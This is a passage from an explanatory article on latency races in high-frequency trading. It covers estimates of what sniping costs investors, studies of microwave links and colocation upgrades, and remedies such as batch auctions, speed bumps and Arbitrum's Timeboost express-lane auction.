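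Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from their London results to the rest of the world. They applied the 0.42 basis points to the value of trading on the world's stock exchanges in 2018, roughly $114 trillion, which gives $4.8 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic produced heavy and volatile trading, the estimate is $6.5 billion to $7 billion. These figures are far larger than the $75 million a year from the S&P 500 fund and futures.

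The extrapolation treats every stock market as if it were London's, but American shares trade on many more exchanges, which may create more opportunities for races. It also covers only shares. Futures, government bonds, currencies and options would add to the total, but by an amount that can't be estimated from London share data.

### How much the estimate depends on the definition

The profit per race hardly changes when the economists alter the time limit, but the number of races changes a great deal.

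| What counts as a race | Races a day, large company | Share of all trading value | Prize, in basis points of all trading | Possible cut in the cost of liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more traders within 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Three or more traders, main time limit | 229 | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
| Two or more traders, main time limit | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| Two or more traders within 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
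| Two or more traders within 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The worldwide prize in 2018 would be $2.3 billion at the lowest rate and $8.4 billion at the highest. Aquilina and colleagues chose 3 milliseconds as the longest limit after consulting people in the industry and the regulator's supervisors. This limit picks up races among competent but slower firms, but it may also include traders who were reacting to the first message. Even the longest limit misses firms that saw they were too late and sent no order.

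Counting only races that include an attempt to cancel lowers both the number of races and their total cost to about 30 percent of the main estimates. Most races were therefore contests between snipers over an offer whose owner had not yet reacted. In about 12 percent of races, somebody had just improved the price, which suggests that traders were rushing for an attractive new offer rather than one that outside news had made out of date. Those races are still contests in speed, but they don't quite match the sniping in the model.

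The data are also more than ten years old and cover only nine weeks. Over those weeks the prize closely followed the amount of trading, which supports using a constant rate for other days. The rate may have changed since 2015, but in the model the prize depends on price jumps and not on how fast firms are, which is a reason to think it has stayed constant. Firms now compete over nanoseconds, so a repeat of the study would need its own time limits. Aquilina and colleagues hoped that regulators elsewhere would collect the messages needed for such a study.

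### Prize, spending, cost to investors and waste

The speed race has several costs, which may differ in size, though people often quote the $5 billion as the cost.

| Amount | What it includes | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | What the winners gain by sniping, or avoid losing by cancelling in time | About $5 billion a year for the world's shares |
| Spending | What racers pay for equipment, staff, links and exchange services | Over $500 million in five years for one route; perhaps $1 billion a year to US exchanges; no total |
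| Cost to investors | The extra they pay to trade because liquidity providers must cover their losses | The same as the prize, if providers pass on every loss |
| Net social waste | Labour and equipment used up, plus worthwhile trades that never happen, minus any benefit that speed brings to others | No direct estimate |

Every dollar of the prize goes to one of three places:

prize = labour and equipment used up + exchanges' profit on speed products + profit the racers keep

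Society loses only the labour and equipment used in the race. The $5 billion prize therefore equals the waste only if racers spend all of it, exchanges make no profit on speed products and nobody else benefits from the speed. Hypothetically, if exchanges made $1 billion of profit on those products and racers kept another $1 billion, $3 billion would go on labour and equipment.

The exchanges' share of the prize should be limited, because trading firms can move their business away from an exchange that charges too much. In the model by Budish and colleagues, the exchanges together can take at most about a fifth. Given their actual income in 2015, that limit implies a prize of at least $3.1 billion to $3.7 billion in American shares alone. The extrapolation from London gives only about $2.7 billion for the three big American exchange groups in 2018. The estimates may differ because the broader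 definitions of a race are closer to the truth, or because many buyers of fast data aren't racing.

Some estimates of the trading firms' income suggest a smaller prize. One analyst whom Laughlin and colleagues cited put the high-frequency trading industry's revenue at $7.2 billion in 2009 and only $1.8 billion in 2012. If revenue had still been that low in 2018, the prize could not have been $2.7 billion, though the lowest of the London-based estimates, about $1.3 billion for the American groups, would still be possible. But other estimates of 2009 revenue went as high as $25 billion, so the racers' revenue is uncertain, and their profit is even less certain.

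Six firms won 82 percent of the London races. As the earlier example showed, free entry can leave as few as six racers, and if that happened here, the six kept little of the prize. The British prize was about £60 million a year, so they would have shared about £49 million, or £8.2 million each on average. If a seventh firm could have joined on equal terms, each would have won £7 million. The seventh would have stayed out only if competing cost at least £7 million a year. If the other six had the same costs, they would have kept at most £1.2 million each, a seventh of their winnings.

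The six could keep much more only if newcomers faced higher costs or couldn't buy what makes the six fast. There are signs of this, since even within the group some firms had an advantage that others had not matched. The firm with the most wins came first in 21 percent of races, while the firms ranked fourth to sixth each came first in about 9 percent. But the top firms also lost often. The firm with the second-most wins came first in 18 percent of races and lost 27 percent. No firm was far enough ahead to stop spending. The evidence suggests that the racers spend a large part of the prize and keep some of it, but we can't tell the proportions from it.

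Part of the spending on staff is also a transfer. Suppose a trading firm pays an engineer $500,000 to save a few nanoseconds, and she would otherwise have earned $300,000 for work worth $300,000 to society. Society loses that $300,000 of work, and the other $200,000 is a gain to her. If her other work would have been worth $1 million, society loses more than her salary. The loss to society when engineers work on speed could therefore be higher or lower than their pay.

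Waste could even exceed the prize. The model assumes that investors always trade, however wide the spread, but real investors may delay or cancel a trade when it costs more, and nobody collects the benefit they give up. Angel doubted that society gains from cutting another microsecond off the time it takes to send data between Chicago and New Jersey. But he did not think this meant regulators should stop the race, because a remedy might also do harm.

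## Does faster trading benefit anyone besides the winners?

Spending on speed is not wasted if it also helps people who aren't racing. Liquidity providers who can update their offers faster might charge investors less, and faster traders might make prices reflect news sooner. Economists have tested both possibilities, and the results depend largely on which traders get faster.

### How speed could make trading cheaper

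Computers made trading cheaper. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, which use fast computers to trade in large volumes, had taken over most of the work of posting offers. Aldridge (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that the early evidence on trading costs was largely favourable. In *High-Frequency Trading Is Good*, a guest post on the blog Cremieux, Sichuan Mala cited a study of the Canadian stock market in which the arrival of these firms between 2008 and 2012 narrowed spreads by about 0.8 basis points. That is more than the 0.53 basis points that sniping cost investors in London.

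According to Mala, a dealer who can change prices only once an hour may be stuck with an out-of-date offer for most of that hour, and so must charge a wider spread than one who can change them every second. Mala compared a standing offer to an option, a contract that gives its holder the right to trade at a fixed price for a limited time. A right that lasts for less time is worth less, so the dealer can charge less for it.

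This works if the dealer gets faster and the buyers don't. If the buyers speed up too, the dealer loses as many races as before. In the earlier £9 example, the half-spread stayed at a penny no matter how fast the firms were.

But a fast liquidity provider can also help investors who aren't trying to snipe anyone. Menkveld and Jovanovic (2011), in *Middlemen in Limit-Order Markets*, modelled a seller who arrives before the buyer. The seller could post an offer and leave, but news might make the price wrong before the buyer arrives, and fear of this prevents some worthwhile trades. A firm whose computers keep the price up to date can bring the two together. When high-frequency traders entered the market they studied, losses to better-informed or quicker traders fell by 23 percent and trade rose by 17 percent. According to their model, the market then achieved about one percentage point more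 of the possible gains from trade. Presenting the work, Menkveld (2012) called the improvement modest and noted that, in theory, the entry of fast traders can also leave people worse off.

### What earlier prices are worth

*Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur, 2016) found that when the US published economic figures such as monthly employment, prices of the S&P 500 fund and futures moved within a tenth of a second. They finished adjusting within five seconds. Earlier research cited in the paper found that in 2000, prices took up to a minute to absorb news about individual companies.

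Mannix's argument about shrinking time advantages applies here. Going from a minute to five seconds saves 55 seconds, while going from five seconds to a tenth of a second saves less than five.

Chordia and colleagues also found that competition had shrunk the prize. They estimated the average profit, across all traders, from trading in the direction of a surprise:

| Year | S&P 500 fund, per announcement | S&P 500 futures, per announcement |
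|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $38,000 | $165,000 |
| 2012 | $24,000 | $62,000 |
| 2013 | $5,000 | $21,000 |
| 2014 | none | $9,000 |

This appears to contradict the steady profits that Budish and colleagues measured between 2005 and 2011. One difference is that everyone knows exactly when these figures will come out, so liquidity providers can be ready. In the first quarter of a second after a release, the best prices for the fund changed about 500 times. Liquidity providers were also offering fewer shares by the end of the period, which left less to snipe, and American markets were calmer after 2011. Most of the London races happened at unscheduled times. The results show that competition can erode sniping profits when providers know when to expect the news, but not that it does so in ordinary trading.

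Even a head start of two seconds may be worth little if enough firms buy it. Until July 2013, Reuters sold some traders early access to a well-known survey of American consumers. Chordia and colleagues found no sign that early access earned these traders extra profits. When the sales stopped, profits from trading on the survey fell no faster than profits from trading on other announcements.

### Rain on the microwave links

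Heavy rain and snow interrupt microwave signals. When this happened between Chicago and New York in 2011 and 2012, the few firms with microwave links had to fall back on the fibre cable their rivals used. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) treats each storm as an experiment, because the weather removed the fastest firms' advantage without changing much else about the market.

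"Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining" studies storms that disrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York. In rain or snow, prices in New York reacted to Chicago futures two milliseconds later than usual, which is the difference between microwave and cable. The paper also measures adverse selection, the losses liquidity providers take when prices move against them after a trade. These losses fell by up to 6.7 percent when the links were down, and investors' trading costs fell by up to 5.2 percent.

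An early draft, *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016), adds up the rain and snow at 83 weather stations along the route in every 15-minute period and compares trading in 100 exchange-traded funds in wet and dry periods. Heavy precipitation affected about a tenth of the periods and typically lasted 49 minutes. In the draft, investors paid an average spread of 1.9 cents on a share worth about $72, so a saving of 5.2 percent would be about a tenth of a cent, or 0.14 basis points.

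Bad weather might also affect traders' moods, so the researchers looked separately at periods when it rained heavily in Ohio but hardly at all near Chicago or New York. The results were similar. Rain over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the links, had no effect. Storms along the route also didn't affect trading costs in the Chicago futures, which makes sense because the news mostly travels from Chicago to New York.

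Spreads fell by more than the liquidity providers' losses did, so providers were earning less per trade. Shkilko and Sokolov suggested that some liquidity providers stay out of the market when they expect faster traders to snipe them, and return when they are at less of a disadvantage. In funds whose spread was already one cent, the smallest the rules allowed, providers offered more shares instead of a better price.

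This finding does not fit the simplest model, which predicts the same spread in rain as in sunshine because the spread doesn't depend on the firms' speed. It therefore suggests that unequal speed adds a cost on top of the cost of sniping between equally fast firms. The storms don't reveal the size of that sniping cost, because traders on the cable still raced each other.

In the winter of 2012–13, a microwave company began selling the price data carried by its network to anyone who subscribed. Competitors soon copied it, and the few firms with private links lost their advantage. After that, rain no longer affected trading costs. Shkilko and Sokolov compared the three months before the change with three months after it and found that spreads and volatility had fallen and trading volume had risen. This comparison agrees with the evidence from the storms but is weaker, because other things may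 have changed over the same winter.

Bill Harts, writing for the Modern Markets Initiative, a trade group for fast trading firms, saw the results as support for open access to technology. Market quality fell when a few firms had microwave links and recovered when everyone could get the data, whatever the weather. Open access deals with the harm from unequal speed, but it doesn't stop firms from building an even faster network, which would make the market unequal again.

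### A faster connection in Stockholm

In September 2012, the Stockholm stock exchange offered traders an even faster form of colocation for an extra fee. The exchange said this cut the time between sending an order and receiving confirmation by more than 20 percent compared with the next best service. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015) studied the effects in *Trading Fast and Slow*. Unlike most researchers, they could see which trading accounts had paid for which connection.

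"Trading Fast and Slow: Colocation and Liquidity" compares trading in the 30 largest Swedish shares during the four weeks before the Stockholm exchange upgraded its colocation service and four weeks after, leaving a two-week gap for firms to install the new equipment. The spread on a trade of 500,000 kronor fell 2 percent, from 420 kronor to 412. The trade size needed to move the price rose from about 761,000 kronor to 822,000. Trading also became cheaper for investors who did not use colocation.

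The firms that bought the upgrade were mostly liquidity providers. Brogaard and colleagues found that these firms lost less to better-informed traders, but most of the improvement came from how they managed their inventory, the shares they held as a result of trading. A firm that has just bought many shares from investors doesn't want many more, so it would normally lower the price at which it offers to buy. After the upgrade, the fastest firms kept offering competitive prices even when their inventories were large, presumably because they could adjust more quickly if prices moved against them. The model by Budish and colleagues leaves out this benefit because it assumes that holding shares costs nothing.

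An earlier draft, *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, 2013), shows that the benefits were uneven. The 58 colocated accounts sniped roughly as much as they provided liquidity. Five minutes after a trade, they had earned an average of 0.13 basis points on the offers they had posted, while accounts without colocation had lost 0.65. Those slower accounts also lost more to better-informed traders after the upgrade than before. An ordinary investor who accepts other people's offers can still gain because the spread is narrower, but a slow trader who posts offers can lose.

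On 27 September, between the two periods, the exchange also began letting traders change the price of an existing order, which might account for some of the improvement. The economists couldn't observe trading on other exchanges, which made up about 40 percent of all trading in these shares.

### Why who gets faster matters

Spreads narrowed by similar amounts after opposite changes in trading speed. They narrowed by 0.14 basis points when rain slowed the fastest American firms, and by 0.16 when the Stockholm exchange sped up the fastest Swedish ones.

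In Stockholm, any firm that paid the fee could have the faster connection, and liquidity providers were the keenest to buy it. In America, a small group had the microwave links and used them mainly to trade against offers that other firms had not yet updated. A connection inside the exchange helps a firm keep up with orders there, including those that affect its own inventory, whereas a microwave link brings news from another city that makes everyone's offers out of date at once.

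Other changes in speed have also had mixed results. Apart from the Shenzhen study, these findings all come from the 2013 Stockholm draft's survey of earlier research.

| What changed | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| 39 exchanges introduced colocation | Trading became cheaper, but prices more volatile |
| Australia's main exchange introduced colocation | Spreads narrowed and investors could trade larger amounts |
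| Deutsche Börse upgraded its system in 2007 | Trading became cheaper |
| Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges, including Stockholm, replaced their system in 2010 | Liquidity providers lost more to better-informed traders |
| Nasdaq in the US became faster twice in 2010 | Spreads did not change, and providers offered fewer shares |
| Some traders in Shenzhen received data faster than others | Effects on trading costs were mixed |

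Two speed upgrades at the Stockholm exchange had opposite results. The 2010 upgrade made the whole exchange faster, while the 2012 upgrade was faster only for firms that paid for it. Menkveld and Zoican, who studied the 2010 upgrade, developed a model that explains how a faster exchange can raise costs. Liquidity providers can update their offers sooner, but snipers can also reach those offers sooner, and fewer ordinary investors' orders arrive in between. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), the model shows that spreads widen only if news arrives often compared with ordinary investors.

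*Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) uses delays at the Shenzhen market's opening as evidence. Congestion made some data channels send out information about orders later than others, for reasons unrelated to the shares. Traders with faster data traded more actively, and prices moved more within each second. The paper attributes the mixed effect on costs to the market's design. Speed helps liquidity providers most where they can buy and sell the same shares all day, but Chinese rules generally prevent investors from selling shares on the day they buy them.

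### When firms buy too much speed

Speed can be useful, but firms can still buy too much of it. *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) models a market in which shares trade in many places. A fast connection helps an investor find the best price, so more worthwhile trades take place. It also lets the investor see information before slower traders do, which makes trading more expensive for them. When firms decide whether to buy speed, they consider the benefit of finding better prices but not the cost to other traders.

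In an invented example, a fast connection costs a firm 8 and is worth 10 to it, but costs other traders a total of 5. The firm buys it and gains 2, while society loses 3. If the connection were worth 15 to the firm, society would gain 2. A ban would prevent both purchases, but a tax of 5 would prevent only the first, because the firm would then pay the connection's full cost to everyone. Biais and colleagues concluded for this reason that taxing investment in speed would be better than banning fast trading. Setting such a tax requires estimating the harm to other traders, which is much harder in a real market than in a model.

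*Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (2020), a set of slides, adds that traders' decisions to buy speed can reinforce each other. As more traders become fast, slow ones do worse and may stop trading, which gives those who remain more reason to buy speed. In some versions of the model, the market can settle with either nobody fast or everybody fast. So the fact that everyone in a market has bought speed doesn't show that everyone is better off with it.

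Whether a race wastes money also depends on what additional trades are worth. In the model of Bongaerts, Kong and Van Achter (2016), as Shkilko and Sokolov describe it, both liquidity providers and the traders who accept their offers compete on speed if each additional trade is worth less than the last. If every trade were equally valuable, faster trading would keep producing gains to set against the cost of the equipment. But an investor gains much more by going from adjusting her holdings once a day to once a minute than by going from once a minute to once a second. Firms may keep spending on speed after most of the useful gains are gone.

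### Small compared with what?

Defenders of high-frequency trading often point out how little it costs. Mala put the industry's workforce at 20,000 to 40,000 people, far smaller than Google's, and its annual revenue at no more than about $50 billion, roughly the same as IKEA's. The cost of sniping in London also looks small, at 53 pence on a £10,000 trade.

IKEA, however, earns its revenue by selling people furniture they want, while revenue from sniping comes out of the spreads investors pay. Comparing the two shows that the industry is small, but not that it is worth what it costs. Even 53 pence is too much if investors get nothing in return.

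Mala also argued that the race limits itself because faster equipment is so expensive that only a few firms will pay for it. Some firms did overspend on the route between Chicago and New York and later cut back. But a high price reduces the number of racers more than it reduces total spending, as the £9 example showed.

His objection to the research by Budish and colleagues is more fundamental. They treat a jump in the Chicago futures price as public news, but often there is no outside news. A large investor may have bought a lot of futures, and traders in New York can only find out by watching the price in Chicago. Mala concluded that the estimated cost of sniping might be an illusion. He is right that such a purchase is private information in Chicago, where whoever sells to the investor may lose money. But by the time the price change reaches New York, every fast firm can see it, and the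 first to arrive can still trade against an out-of-date offer, so the race remains even when there is no outside news.

The most common defence of faster trading is that trades cost less than they used to, but this comparison is easy to misread. Suppose that computers cut the cost of a £10,000 trade from £10 to £3, and that 50 pence of the remaining £3 pays for sniping. Investors save £7, and would save another 50 pence if the sniping stopped. The £7 saving justifies the 50 pence only if investors can't have the saving without the sniping. Budish and colleagues therefore compared continuous trading with an exchange where speed matters less, instead of with the slower markets of the 1990s.

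Menkveld and Jovanovic, whose model is often cited in support of fast trading, compared its benefits with those of a different market design. The entry of high-frequency traders let the market capture one percentage point more of the possible gains from trade. A well-designed auction, in which buyers and sellers submit their prices together, would let it capture ten points more. The auction figure comes from a model, and an actual exchange might fall well short of it. Even so, the comparison implies that most of the available improvement comes from changing how the market works, and little from making traders faster.

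The word "wasteful" fits the Chicago–New York microwave links. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that the links cost about $250 million to build and run for five years. Investors paid more to trade while only a few firms had access, and on Harts's account the market merely returned to where it had started once everyone did. The public's gain was that prices reached New Jersey about two milliseconds sooner.

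The Stockholm upgrade is harder to call wasteful, because investors paid less. Even there, liquidity providers had a reason to keep up, since accounts without colocation lost more to better-informed traders after the upgrade. Nobody has published what the firms spent, so we can't tell whether investors' savings exceeded the cost. Investors saved because the upgrade let liquidity providers handle larger inventories. Another upgrade would help investors only if it raised that capacity again, but each firm would have a reason to buy it as soon as its rivals did.

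## Which remedies have been tried in trading, and what did they do?

In the earlier example, a liquidity provider is offering a share at 101 pence when news raises its value to 110, and the 9 pence goes to whoever's message the exchange processes first. Each remedy that exchanges and economists have tried changes one part of this process. A batch auction removes the queue of messages, a speed bump delays some or all of the messages, and a priority auction keeps the queue but sells first place.

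### Batch auctions

A frequent batch auction collects orders for a short interval, perhaps 100 milliseconds, and then executes them together at the price where supply equals demand. Traders gain nothing by arriving early in the interval. If too many buyers bid exactly that price, the exchange divides the shares among them in proportion to the size of their orders.

The provider therefore has until the end of the interval to cancel. If a sniper can react 100 microseconds sooner than the provider, that lead matters only when the news arrives so late in the interval that the sniper makes the deadline and the provider misses it. This window lasts 100 microseconds, one thousandth of the interval. With 100 price jumps a day, as in the £9 example, a jump would fall in the window about once every ten days, so the lead would be worth about a penny a day.

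Competition on price removes most of the provider's remaining loss. In an auction, unlike on a continuous exchange, a sniper who bids 105 loses to one who bids 109, so snipers bid the price up to nearly 110. Everyone in the auction trades at the same price, so the provider sells for almost 110 and loses very little. This requires at least two snipers who saw the news in time, which is likely when the news is public. Even a provider who is 10 milliseconds slower than the snipers, and so misses the deadline for a tenth of all news, would be fairly safe.

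Laboratory evidence supports the theory. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) describes an experiment by Aldrich and López Vargas in which participants chose trading strategies and software carried them out, much as at a trading firm. The market was more liquid with frequent batch auctions than with continuous trading.

Batch auctions have a less favourable record in Taiwan, where the stock exchange ran them for years and then gave them up. Aldridge reviews two studies of the exchange. Twu and Wang examined 2010 to 2014, when the exchange cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5. The shorter interval had mixed effects on how well prices reflected information, but the market worked better overall. Lee and colleagues examined the switch to continuous trading in 2020. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices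 more accurate, while large companies' share prices barely improved. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the smaller companies' shares.

These intervals were at least 50 times longer than the one Budish and colleagues had in mind, and the length changes the bargain:

| Interval | How often a lead of 100 microseconds matters | Average wait for the next auction |
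|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 1 time in 1,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 1 time in 50,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| 25 seconds | 1 time in 250,000 | 12.5 seconds |

Almost all the protection against sniping comes from the first tenth of a second of batching, so Taiwan's longer batches mostly made investors wait, with hardly any extra benefit.

Aldridge objects to any batching, because no trade can produce a new price between auctions. She cites a model by Du and Zhu in which auctions work best when held far more often than news arrives, if the news comes at unpredictable times. She concludes that periodic auctions replace the harm of an arms race with the harm of slower prices. That is true of any interval, but if Mannix was right that earlier prices lose their value as the time saved shrinks, a delay of a twentieth of a second should do very little harm. The Taiwanese results can't settle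 this, because neither study covers an interval anywhere near that short.

Several European exchanges run periodic auctions beside their continuous markets. These auctions grew after the EU capped trading in dark pools, venues that hide orders until they have traded. The EU's markets regulator reviewed the auctions in 2019 and, according to Aldridge, found that 99.9 percent of the orders took their price from another market and that about 80 percent traded at the midpoint of the spread there. The auctions let some investors trade outside the race, but the market that supplied the prices was still continuous, so traders there had the same reason to be fast.

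### A delay for everyone

Speed bumps have been easier to introduce, because an exchange can add one without changing how it matches orders. Khapko and Zoican list those that exchanges had started by mid-2019:

| Exchange | Start | Orders delayed | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | October 2013 | All | 350 microseconds |
| Aequitas NEO, Canada | March 2015 | Those that take liquidity | 3–9 milliseconds |
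| TSX Alpha, Canada | September 2015 | Those that take liquidity | 1–3 milliseconds |
| Thomson Reuters, United States | June 2016 | All except cancellations | 0–3 milliseconds |
| NYSE American, United States | July 2017 | All | 350 microseconds |
| Eurex, Germany | June 2019 | Those that take liquidity | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

An order takes liquidity if it trades against a standing offer. Snipers' orders do this, and so do the orders of ordinary investors who want to trade immediately.

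Delaying every message by 350 microseconds doesn't change which one arrives first, but it can protect a pegged order, whose price the exchange itself moves as the best price on other exchanges changes. If the exchange adjusts that price without delay while the snipers' orders wait, the price is no longer out of date when they arrive. In Aldrich and Friedman's (2018) model of a market with pegged orders and this kind of delay, the delay could make trading cheaper, but traders usually had to wait longer or give up more to get their orders filled.

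The field evidence on IEX's delay is mildly favourable. Khapko and Zoican cite a study by Hu, which found that spreads narrowed and liquidity providers lost less to better-informed traders after the US regulator approved IEX as a national exchange. But IEX had been using its delay since 2013, so the study compares the market before and after approval rather than with and without a delay.

### A delay for snipers only

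An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that take liquidity but lets providers cancel immediately. In the example, a sniper's order to buy at 101 pence might wait 3 milliseconds while the provider's cancellation goes straight through. The provider then only has to react before the delay ends, even if the snipers are faster. Budish and colleagues regard this and the frequent batch auction as the two designs that could, in theory, stop sniping.

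Delaying incoming orders can also hurt investors, because the exchange can't tell them from snipers. Suppose an investor wants 3,000 shares and sends orders for 1,000 to each of three exchanges, one of which delays incoming orders. The orders at the other two trade immediately. A fast provider on the exchange with the delay sees those trades, guesses that more buying is coming and cancels its offer before the investor's last order gets through. The investor gets 2,000 shares and has to pay more for the rest.

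Toronto's TSX Alpha exchange introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds for liquidity-taking orders in September 2015. According to Khapko and Zoican, Chen and colleagues found that liquidity then fell across the Canadian market, and that fast providers could watch other exchanges and cancel their orders on Alpha before the delayed orders arrived. Anderson and colleagues studied the same event and found no effect on liquidity across the market. Investors who often used Alpha also had more of their orders filled, and in larger amounts, than those who used it less.

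Neither result can be attributed to the delay alone, because Alpha changed its fees at the same time. According to the consultancy Greenwich, Alpha also introduced minimum order sizes, so the Canadian regulator could not isolate the delay's effect in its 2018 study.

A cleaner comparison comes from Eurex, which in June 2019 began delaying liquidity-taking orders in options on French and German shares. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, matched trades in French share options and compared the change in liquidity on Eurex with the change for similar trades without the delay. The calculation allowed for possible effects of the delay on trading elsewhere. Liquidity on Eurex improved significantly, and Le Moign concluded that the delay had protected providers from traders who knew more or reacted sooner. Options may suit such a delay better than shares, because a company's shares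 trade on many exchanges, so a provider can often see an investor's order coming.

### Do speed bumps reduce spending on speed?

Trading firms keep their spending secret, so Khapko and Zoican studied this question in a laboratory. In September 2019 they recruited 56 undergraduates at the University of Toronto and put nearly all of them in groups of three. In each of 32 rounds, a trade worth 100 experimental coins became available, and the student whose order arrived first received all 100. A computer played the liquidity provider and cancelled the offer after a random time that averaged 5 seconds. If it cancelled before any order arrived, nobody earned anything.

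Before each round, the students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. A student who spent nothing took 5 seconds on average, while one who spent everything took between half a second and 2 seconds, depending on the technology assigned to the group. Some rounds had no speed bump. The others had a fixed or random delay averaging 1, 3 or 5 seconds, which applied either to everyone or only to the students.

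With a fixed delay for the students only, their chances follow from the set-up. If speed is the average number of orders per second that a trader could get through, then:

chance of winning = own speed / (all students' speeds + computer's speed) × e^(−computer's speed × delay)

The fraction has the same form as Loury's chance of winning a patent race. The second factor is the probability that the computer has still not cancelled when the delay ends, and it is the same for every student. The computer cancels at a rate of one fifth per second, so a 5-second delay makes this factor 0.37. For a student, that is equivalent to cutting the prize from 100 coins to 37. If the delay also applies to the computer, the factor disappears and the delay has no effect.

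On average, the students spent the following shares of their coins on speed:

| | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 75% | – |
| Delay for everyone | 75% | 71% |
| Delay for students only | 60% | 59% |

A fixed delay for everyone had no effect, as the theory predicts. Delaying only the students cut their spending by about 20 percent, and lengthening that delay by 2 seconds cut it by roughly another 8 percent. Khapko and Zoican found no significant difference in spending when everyone faced random delays, though they had expected an increase because a student might gain from a rival's bad luck.

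The students kept spending because they were still racing each other. The computer sometimes fails to cancel in time, however fast it is, and then the fastest student wins. The experiment probably understates what a long asymmetric delay could do, since its longest fixed delay only equalled the computer's average reaction time. By the formula, a delay ten times the provider's reaction time would cut the snipers' chances by a factor of about 22,000. The fastest firms react in microseconds, so a delay of 3 milliseconds is long for them, though perhaps not for a slower provider. The result also comes from a single session with a few dozen students, who could spend coins worth at most 10 Canadian dollars a round.

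### Selling the front of the queue

An exchange can also let traders keep competing to be first, but by bidding in an auction. If traders would spend £9 on equipment to be first, the exchange can collect that money instead, and nobody needs to build another cable. Arbitrum, a blockchain network, tested this from April 2025.

Arbitrum processes transactions cheaply and then records them on the larger Ethereum blockchain. A single computer, the sequencer, sets their order, and before the test it took them in the order they arrived. People trade tokens on Arbitrum through automated exchanges whose prices change only when somebody trades. When a token's price moves on a large outside exchange such as Binance, the price on Arbitrum is out of date until a trader takes advantage of the difference. This is the same as sniping, except that the provider can't cancel.

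Better cables are less useful here than in Chicago, because messages reach the sequencer over public networks with random delays. Traders instead send several copies of the same transaction, hoping one gets through early. Losing copies can fail and still cost the sender a fee, and many of these failures stay on the public record, unlike the losing messages in London.

In Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, a trader's chance of winning is the number of copies that trader sends divided by the number everyone sends. With N traders, a prize of V and a cost of C for each copy, each trader sends:

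copies = (N − 1)/N² × V/C

Suppose five traders compete for $100 and each copy of a transaction costs $1 to send. Each trader sends 16 copies, so together they spend $80 and keep an average of $4 each. On a blockchain the fees go to the network, so they are not entirely wasted, but the 79 failed copies take up space that other users could have used.

If one trader can buy a head start, the others have less to gain from extra copies and send fewer. The winner has more to gain and sends more, but in the model the others cut back by more, so the total falls. Traders will bid up to the difference between what they expect to earn with the head start and without it. Capponi and Zhu showed that the network then collects more overall, even though it loses some of the fees from failed copies.

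*Buying Time* (Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal by Arbitrum's developers, would have ranked each transaction by a score that combined its arrival time with a bid. Timeboost, the version Arbitrum launched, instead sold a head start one minute at a time. Traders sent sealed bids in the minute before. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, or a set minimum if nobody else bid. For the next minute, the sequencer processed the winner's transactions immediately through an "express lane" and delayed everyone else's by 200 milliseconds.

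### Did the race stop on Arbitrum?

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four similar networks (Base, Optimism, Polygon and Avalanche) in the two months before and the two months after the launch. They counted a transaction as a repeat if the same sender had sent an identical one within two seconds. Repeats on Arbitrum fell by 0.7 standard deviations relative to the other networks, while income from failed repeats and the auction rose by about the same amount. A simpler analysis of Arbitrum alone implies that repeats fell by roughly 36 to 44 percent and income about doubled.

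Some of the repeats may have been unrelated to racing, but that should have been true of the other networks as well. The bigger weakness is that the study ends two months after the launch, before traders had fully adapted to the auction. It also can't show whether they spent less on servers and connections, because a blockchain doesn't record that spending.

*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres 2025, later extended to April 2026) covers a full year and 494,608 auctions. The share of Arbitrum transactions that failed fell from 13.8 percent before the launch to 12.6 percent after it. In the express lane, 30 percent failed. The lane carried 4.5 percent of transactions but had 11 percent of the failures, and the paper concluded that Timeboost had moved the spam rather than eliminated it. Transactions can fail for many reasons, so the failure rate is a looser measure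 of racing than identical copies are. The early fall in repeats could therefore be real even though the failure rate hardly changed.

Competition in the auctions was also limited. Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, won 77 percent of them, and a third company, Kairos, won nearly all the rest. Messias and Torres estimate that Wintermute and Selini paid Arbitrum about 2,090 ether (Ethereum's currency) for rounds in which express-lane trades earned about 4,910. Arbitrum therefore collected roughly 42 percent of the gains, or less if the estimates missed some of the trades. A small trader who had given up bidding wrote on Arbitrum's forum that smaller traders couldn't afford to match Wintermute's bids because it had so much more capital to trade with during each minute it won.

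### How resale weakened the auction

Kairos won minutes in the express lane and resold access to other traders one transaction at a time. It ran its own small auctions about every 100 milliseconds and sold subscriptions to firms that traded on price changes elsewhere. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi, 2026) traces what happened when the two big firms became its customers.

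On 12 February 2026, Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding seriously against each other and began to buy access from Kairos. For the next six days Kairos won 99.6 percent of auctions, usually for little more than the minimum of 0.001 ether. Arbitrum responded by raising the minimum to 0.0075 ether, and only 194 of about 10,000 auctions in the following week received any bids. When it restored the old minimum on 25 February, all three companies resumed bidding, but Wintermute and Selini mostly offered close to the minimum. The winner now paid about 15 percent of its own bid, compared with about 63 percent before the change, although the two firms' estimated trading profits were much the same.

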